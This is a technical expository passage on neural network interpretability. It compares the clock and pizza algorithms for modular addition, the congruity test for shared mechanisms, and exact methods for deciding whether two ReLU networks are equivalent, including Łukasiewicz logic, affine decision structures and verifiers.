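Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the clock, and describe a second one that they call the pizza. They worked modulo 59, so here w = 2πk/59. For a single frequency, the two algorithms give the answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the direction the hour hand points at 6:30, and the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, where the hand points at 12:30. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. In general, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one such line, so the network can find the sum from the line if it ignores which side of the centre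 the midpoint is on.

An absolute value does this, and two ReLU units can compute one, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The line gives only half the angle of the sum, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which restores the full angle. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from a by values from b. Zhong and colleagues argue that a transformer can do this with attention, which weights and combines information from different positions.

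The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| falls to 0.027 for the nearest cases. The network compensates by using several circles of different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three still had perfect accuracy.

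They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the score responds the same way to both. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the pizza algorithm because of the factor that contains a − b.

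The pizza network had constant attention, and the clock network had ordinary learned attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future study. All of these networks that are right on every pair have the same 113 ANFs.

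### Are they really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describing both algorithms as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer.

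McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies only needs to grow with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that, with probability at least one half, four random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4, out of a maximum score of 4. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies, which fits this well.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They took a pizza model and a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons of one frequency together. In both models, two coordinates explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm, not the circle expected from the clock. They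 also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In both kinds of network, most of these pairs were close to a = b.

A theorem in the paper supports this conclusion. Suppose the input to each neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b. If the two waves always have the same phase, the neurons of one frequency form a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the clock's circle. However, the theorem's assumption already contains most of this result, since the clock multiplies waves in a by waves in b and the assumed form contains no products. The argument therefore depends on the measurements.

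These show that the two kinds of network are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but some differences remain, and they seem to be differences of degree. A few neurons in networks with learned attention also contain a wave in a + b, as they would in a clock. Gradient symmetricity still differs clearly between the two groups on average, although neither of the old measures separates every pair of networks.

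The results of Nanda and colleagues may be compatible with this, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of waves. Nanda and colleagues found such products in neurons after the ReLU, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at neurons before it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm, which depends on the level of detail we choose. Nearly all the networks work by intersecting groups of likely answers, so at that level they use the same algorithm. But almost no two use the same set of frequencies, so they differ if we count the frequencies as part of the algorithm.

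### Testing for a shared mechanism without extracting it

Sun and Toneva avoid describing the algorithm at all. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every such network, so they make variants of the two networks they have, and check whether the two sets of variants can be told apart. The test, which they call congruity, works as follows:

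1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers. Call them A and A′ for the first network, and B and B′ for the second.
2. Score a point if the hidden values of A are at least as close to those of A′ as to those of B.
3. Score a point if the hidden values of B are at least as close to those of B′ as to those of A.
4. Repeat many times, calculate the average number of points per round, s, and return 1 − |s − 1|.

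The distance between two networks is the larger of the two errors from predicting each network's hidden values from the other's with a linear map. If the networks share a mechanism, their variants should be interchangeable, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and s and the result are both about 1. If the mechanisms are clearly different, every variant is closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the other network, so s is 2 and the result is 0.

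The average can also be a perfect 1 when the two sets are easy to tell apart. This can happen when the variants of the first network are nearly identical and those of the second are scattered widely around them, so that a point is always scored in step 2 and never in step 3. Reporting the two averages separately would reveal this.

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on a task where they knew the algorithms. The network reads ten numbers from 1 to 10 and decides whether each number occurs exactly once, which makes the list a permutation. They wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list first and then check

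- that the gaps between neighbours are all equal,
- that adding each number's position to it gives the same total everywhere (after sorting in descending order),
- that pairing the list with its reverse gives equal sums, or
- that odd and even numbers alternate.

The other two algorithms don't sort the list. One looks for two equal numbers. The second replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats.

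They turned each solution into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different solutions that both sort, and 0.01 between a solution that sorts and one that doesn't. The score therefore seems to reflect how much two algorithms have in common, not just whether they are identical.

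The setting was favourable for the test because Sun and Toneva trained the variants so that swapping internal values had the same effect as in the original transformer. This encourages all variants of a solution to store the same intermediate results. Networks that learn the same algorithm independently may store it in less similar ways.

If each number is encoded as one active bit among ten, the ANF of a correct permutation-detection network has one monomial for each of the 3,628,800 permutations. By a hand calculation, this ANF is the determinant of a 10-by-10 table of bits with XOR as addition, so Gaussian elimination can evaluate it quickly without writing it out. A perfect implementation of any solution would have this ANF. The trained variants were at least 96% accurate, so two of them could disagree on up to 8% of the test lists. Their ANFs probably differ even when they use the same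 solution.

The ANF can also reveal mistakes that congruity isn't designed to find. Taken literally, the first solution accepts a list of ten 2s because all the gaps are 0, while the fourth rejects it because every entry is even. In ANF, the first solution has ten extra monomials, one for each list that repeats a single number. A random list has a one-in-a-billion chance of being one of these ten.

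### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. To make variants, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence with the two names swapped.

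Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies and suggests that researchers could analyse a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with high congruity. But models in the same family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their hidden values similar whatever algorithm they use. Comparing two models from the same family that use different algorithms would be a better test. The two smallest Pythia models also each scored higher than expected with one GPT-2 model, which the paper can't fully explain.

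Another experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for all words together and higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence. Sun and Toneva suggest that these predictions depend more on grammar. However, a score of 0.48 is hard to interpret because four different sorting algorithms average 0.43.

### What the test assumes

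To make variants, we have to know which parts of a network don't matter for the task. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general, but Sun and Toneva point out that they only need to find parts that are individually unimportant, which takes much less computation. But such parts can be important together. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, removing either one has no effect, but removing both does. The variants may then no longer share the original's mechanism, so we should at least check that they still give the same answers.

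The choice of changes also determines the level of detail at which the test compares algorithms. Sun and Toneva prove that we have to choose some level. If we allow any level of detail, any two networks with the same outputs share a description, the function itself. They then count as having the same mechanism just because they compute the same function, which comparing their ANFs already tests.

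The other main assumption is that linear maps are the right way to compare hidden values. Sun and Toneva justify this with the hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly, and note that their framework also allows other measures. For modular addition, a linear comparison would probably be too strict. No linear map can turn a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 35, so two networks with no frequencies in common would look different from the first layer onward, even if both add by rotating. A torus and a disc would also look different, because we can get the disc from the torus by adding coordinates but can't recover the torus from the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as versions of one solution.

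Sun and Toneva also give bounds that relate the linear distance between two networks' hidden values to the distance between their algorithms. The upper bound becomes weak when the variants of each algorithm differ a lot. The lower bound is meant to show that a large linear distance implies different algorithms. It subtracts several error terms from the linear distance, but a lemma in the appendix implies that these terms always add up to at least the linear distance. The lower bound is therefore never above zero, so it cannot show that two networks use different algorithms.

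Congruity is best read as statistical evidence. A low score shows that a linear comparison can separate the two sets of variants on the inputs tested. A high score is weaker evidence, because a better comparison might separate them where this one failed. Neither score identifies the algorithm or establishes whether the networks agree on every input. Identical ANFs prove agreement on every valid input, but they are equally consistent with the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a memorised addition table.

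A third approach compares the weights directly. *A rigorous metric for deciding when two neural networks are equivalent* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarity score that is unaffected by symmetries of the weights, but it applies only to networks built from tensor operations.

Sun and Toneva haven't tried congruity on modular addition, which would be a good test of it. Networks with the same architecture and the same ANFs can use different frequencies, and we can read the frequencies from the weights. If two networks that share all their frequencies scored high and two that share none scored low, we would know that congruity counts the choice of frequencies as part of the algorithm.

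## Comparing ReLU networks exactly with many-valued logic

Identical ANFs prove that two networks agree on every bit string. But many networks also accept numbers between 0 and 1, such as the grey level of a pixel, and on those they can still disagree. Here are two formulas for XOR that a ReLU network can compute:

f = |x1 − x2|

g = x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1, x2 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
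| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both have the ANF x1 + x2. By a hand calculation, g − f is twice the smallest of x1, x2, 1 − x1 and 1 − x2. The formulas therefore agree if at least one input is 0 or 1, and disagree everywhere else in the square. If we threshold both at 0.5, f outputs 1 on a quarter of the square and g on three quarters, so the resulting classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

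The gap can be even larger. If we give g the same number x twice, the output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) studies networks that apply this function s times in a row, which gives a zigzag with 2^s straight pieces. The zigzag is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so it has the same ANF as a network that always outputs 0. With s = 10, it is 0 at 513 evenly spaced points and reaches 1 halfway between each pair of neighbours.

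### A logic with values between 0 and 1

Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, extends Boolean logic to truth values anywhere from 0 to 1. Its operations are

- NOT x = 1 − x,
- x OR y = min(1, x + y),
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1).

On bits, these are the ordinary NOT, OR and AND. Papers on this logic write its OR as ⊕, which in most other fields means XOR. In this section, OR, AND and NOT have the meanings in the list.

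The two XOR formulas that we compared for the small trained network represent the same function in Boolean logic but different functions in Łukasiewicz logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2) gives f, and (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2) gives g.

This logic suits ReLU networks because of the functions its formulas describe. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that these are exactly the continuous functions with values from 0 to 1 that consist of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. Zhang and Bölcskei show that ReLU networks with whole-number weights and biases compute the same class of functions, as long as the inputs and the output stay between 0 and 1.

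### Translating a network into a formula

Their method first replaces each ReLU unit with units that can't exceed 1. Write clip(t) for min(1, max(0, t)). Take the unit max(0, A + B − C), which has the whole-number weights of the three-input neuron from the first section. Its sum can reach 2, so it becomes

clip(A + B − C) + clip(A + B − C − 1).

The next step removes one variable at a time from each clipped unit. If r is the rest of the sum, then

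clip(r + A) = (clip(r) OR A) AND clip(r + 1).

To see why, suppose r is between −1 and 0. The bracket is then just A, and the AND adds r + 1 and subtracts 1. If r is between 0 and 1, clip(r + 1) is 1, and the OR adds A to r up to a maximum of 1. In the example, r is B − C, so clip(r) is B AND NOT C, and clip(r + 1) is B OR NOT C. The first clipped unit is therefore

((B AND NOT C) OR A) AND (B OR NOT C).

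At A = 0.6, B = 0.2 and C = 0.7, this formula gives 0.6 AND 0.5 = 0.1, which equals A + B − C. On bits, the formula computes the same function as the three-input neuron. The second clipped unit becomes A AND B AND NOT C.

Finally, we substitute the formulas of each layer into those of the next. In the XOR network that computes g, the unit max(0, x1 + x2), which takes three values when the inputs are bits, splits into x1 OR x2 and x1 AND x2. The other hidden unit is also x1 AND x2. After we merge the two copies of x1 AND x2, the output is (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2), as above.

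Each use of the rule lowers a weight by 1, so it works directly only for whole-number weights. For fractional weights with common denominator s, Zhang and Bölcskei replace a clipped unit with s units whose weights are s times as large, and divide their sum by s. This requires adding division to the logic. For arbitrary real weights, they add multiplication by any constant from 0 to 1 to the logic.

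The formulas can become very long. If the absolute values of a clipped unit's weights add up to m, its formula contains at most 2^m − 1 occurrences of variables. The neuron's original weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 have a common denominator of 20, which gives 20 units with weights 23, 19 and −21. For each unit, m is 63 and the limit is about 9 × 10^18. Most of this is repetition, because at most k + 1 different biases can occur after k uses of the rule. If we write each distinct part once and reuse it, 2,016 parts are enough for each unit. Decision diagrams for single neurons are small for the same reason.

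Different networks for the same function can also give formulas of very different lengths. Zhang and Bölcskei get a formula with 4^s occurrences of x from a deep network for the zigzag, while the length grows like 2^(2^(s+1)) when the network has one hidden layer. For s = 5, that is 1,024 compared with a number on the order of 10^19. They also built networks from random formulas, and translating the deep versions back gave formulas almost as short as the originals. These tests didn't include trained networks, whose weights are unlikely to follow a short formula.

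### Rewriting one formula into another

Equivalent networks can have different formulas, so we need a way to tell whether two formulas describe the same function. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei prove that two networks with whole-number weights compute the same function on all inputs from 0 to 1 exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one network's formula into the other's. The proof relies on a completeness theorem by C. C. Chang from the 1950s. With extra axioms, the result also holds for rational and real weights. The result does not cover networks with certain superfluous parts, such as hidden units that are never active.

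For example, the larger of x1 and x2 is both x2 + max(0, x1 − x2) and x1 + max(0, x2 − x1). The corresponding formulas are

(x1 AND NOT x2) OR x2 and (x2 AND NOT x1) OR x1,

and one of the axioms states that these are equal.

Some axioms relate networks that we can't turn into each other by reordering neurons or rescaling weights. For example, the formulas x AND (y AND z) and (x AND y) AND z both equal max(0, x + y + z − 2). But a network built from the first formula contains the hidden unit max(0, y + z − 1), while one built from the second contains max(0, x + y − 1).

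Adding the axiom x OR x = x turns Łukasiewicz logic into Boolean logic. The axiom holds for 0 and 1 but is false for most numbers, since 0.3 OR 0.3 is 0.6. With it, we can rewrite the formula for f into the one for g. The paper also gives axioms for inputs on a grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. The formulas f and g are equivalent for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which allows the input 0.5. The ten-round zigzag and the network that always outputs 0 are equivalent for k = 512 but not for k = 1,024. We can therefore ask how many binary digits the inputs must have before two networks begin to differ.

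### Why this doesn't give a practical canonical form

The theorem guarantees that a sequence of rewriting steps exists, but doesn't give a method for finding one. To compare two Boolean formulas, we can multiply out and cancel until both are in ANF. In Łukasiewicz logic we can't multiply out, because 0.5 AND (0.5 OR 0.5) is 0.5, while (0.5 AND 0.5) OR (0.5 AND 0.5) is 0.

Zhang and Bölcskei leave open whether some other set of rules always leads equivalent formulas to the same result. Canonical forms for this logic exist, but the known ones start from the function's linear pieces, and a network can have exponentially many of those. The graph of formulas that Zhang and Bölcskei extract from a network isn't canonical, since it keeps the network's layers. We could try all possible sequences of steps, which would eventually succeed if the networks were equivalent. But we wouldn't know how long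 to wait, and the search would never end if they weren't equivalent.

As with step activations, there is probably no fast method that works for every network. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) notes that deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula is always 1 is coNP-complete. The argument we used for ORs of ANDs therefore also rules out a polynomial-time canonical form here, unless P = NP.

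### A short description that isn't canonical

Preto and Finger show that we can still describe a network compactly if we don't need the description to be canonical. Zhang and Bölcskei's translation can grow exponentially because a ReLU unit that can reach a large value M becomes about M clipped units, and because substitution copies a hidden unit's formula into every place that uses it.

To avoid the first problem, Preto and Finger divide each hidden unit's output by an upper limit on its value and multiply the next layer's weights by the same number. This keeps every hidden value between 0 and 1 without changing the number of neurons. To avoid the second problem, they give each hidden unit's output its own variable and use that variable wherever the output is needed.

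The result is a formula together with side conditions on the extra variables. These conditions can also express fractions without adding division to the logic. For example, z is a third of x if z OR z OR z equals x and z is at most 1/3. Without the second condition, z could be anything from 1/3 to 1 when x is 1. The number 1/3 can itself be expressed as the only solution of y = NOT (y OR y).

They prove that the size of this description and the time needed to build it grow only polynomially with the size of the network. For random networks with ten hidden layers of 50 units, building it took at most five seconds on average. However, their program rounds the weights to fractions of limited size. The rounding may be harmless for many purposes, but a test of exact equivalence would apply to the rounded networks rather than the originals.

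Preto and Finger don't compare networks, but their descriptions would let us do so. We could give a solver the same equivalence query as for the digit classifiers, using numbers instead of bits, with shared input variables and both networks' side conditions. Answering it may still take exponential time.

### Subtracting one network from another

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) compares ReLU networks by turning each one into a typed affine decision structure, without translating it into logic. This structure resembles a decision diagram, but each test is a linear inequality in the inputs and each path ends in a linear formula instead of a bit.

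The method builds the structure by following the network's computation with variables in place of numbers. At each ReLU unit, the path splits in two, depending on whether the unit's sum is negative. The method then removes tests whose results follow from earlier ones. f and g each need only one test. For f, the output is x1 − x2 if x1 ≥ x2, and x2 − x1 otherwise. For g, the output is 2 − x1 − x2 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and x1 + x2 otherwise.

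To subtract two networks, they attach a copy of one structure to every end point of the other and subtract the linear formulas. For g − f, a hand calculation gives:

| | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | x1 + x2 < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 | 2 − 2x1 | 2x2 |
| x1 < x2 | 2 − 2x2 | 2x1 |

Two networks are equivalent exactly when every entry is 0 throughout its region. Together, the entries are the counterpart of the difference function for bits, and they also show how much the outputs differ.

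Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on XOR with the same architecture but different training settings. Both came close to the right values on the four bit strings, so with a threshold of 0.5 they have the same ANF. Their outputs differ between these points, and the difference structure shows exactly where each network's output is larger. Both networks were far larger than the two-unit network for f because much smaller ones failed to learn the task.

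Two separately trained networks will hardly ever have exactly equal outputs, so it is often more useful to ask whether they always agree to within some tolerance ε. If d is the difference, the function

max(0, d − ε) + max(0, −d − ε)

is 0 everywhere exactly when the outputs never differ by more than ε. Schlüter and colleagues can compute this with the same operations. They can also add a threshold to each network and find all inputs that the resulting classifiers label differently.

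These structures aren't canonical. Two OBDDs over bits can test the same variables in the same order, but the tests here are inequalities that depend on the weights, and two trained networks almost never share one. Schlüter and colleagues expect that putting the inequalities in a fixed order would typically make the structures doubly exponential in the number of neurons. They can test equivalence without a canonical form by checking whether the difference between two networks is 0.

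The amount of computation in a comparison is roughly the product of the two networks' numbers of linear regions, each of which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice, there can be far fewer regions. Preto and Finger mention three random networks with 35 hidden units that had 50, 156 and 638 regions, although 35 units have about 34 billion on/off patterns. Comparing two networks with 638 regions each would involve at most 407,044 pairs of regions. Schlüter and colleagues say that their method needs special measures to scale to images of digits.

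### Bounding the difference

Verifiers for ReLU networks can avoid listing every region. Zhang and Bölcskei use one such method, branch-and-bound, to check that a network's output stays between 0 and 1. It calculates bounds on the output over a whole set of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the set into smaller ones, or splits the problem into two cases, one where a given ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive.

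To compare two networks, we can apply the method to the difference between their outputs. If we bounded each output separately, two identical networks with outputs between 0 and 1 could seem to differ by as much as 1, so some verifiers track the difference itself through the layers. In the example of the larger of two numbers, one split is enough, because both networks output x1 if x1 ≥ x2 and x2 otherwise.

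Exact equivalence is harder to prove this way than agreement within a tolerance. Suppose the verifier shows that the difference is between −0.001 and 0.001 on some set of inputs. This is enough for a tolerance of 0.01, but for exact equivalence the verifier has to keep splitting until both bounds are exactly 0. In the worst case, it has to consider every combination of active and inactive units. Tighter bounds let it avoid more splits, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine whether a comparison is feasible.
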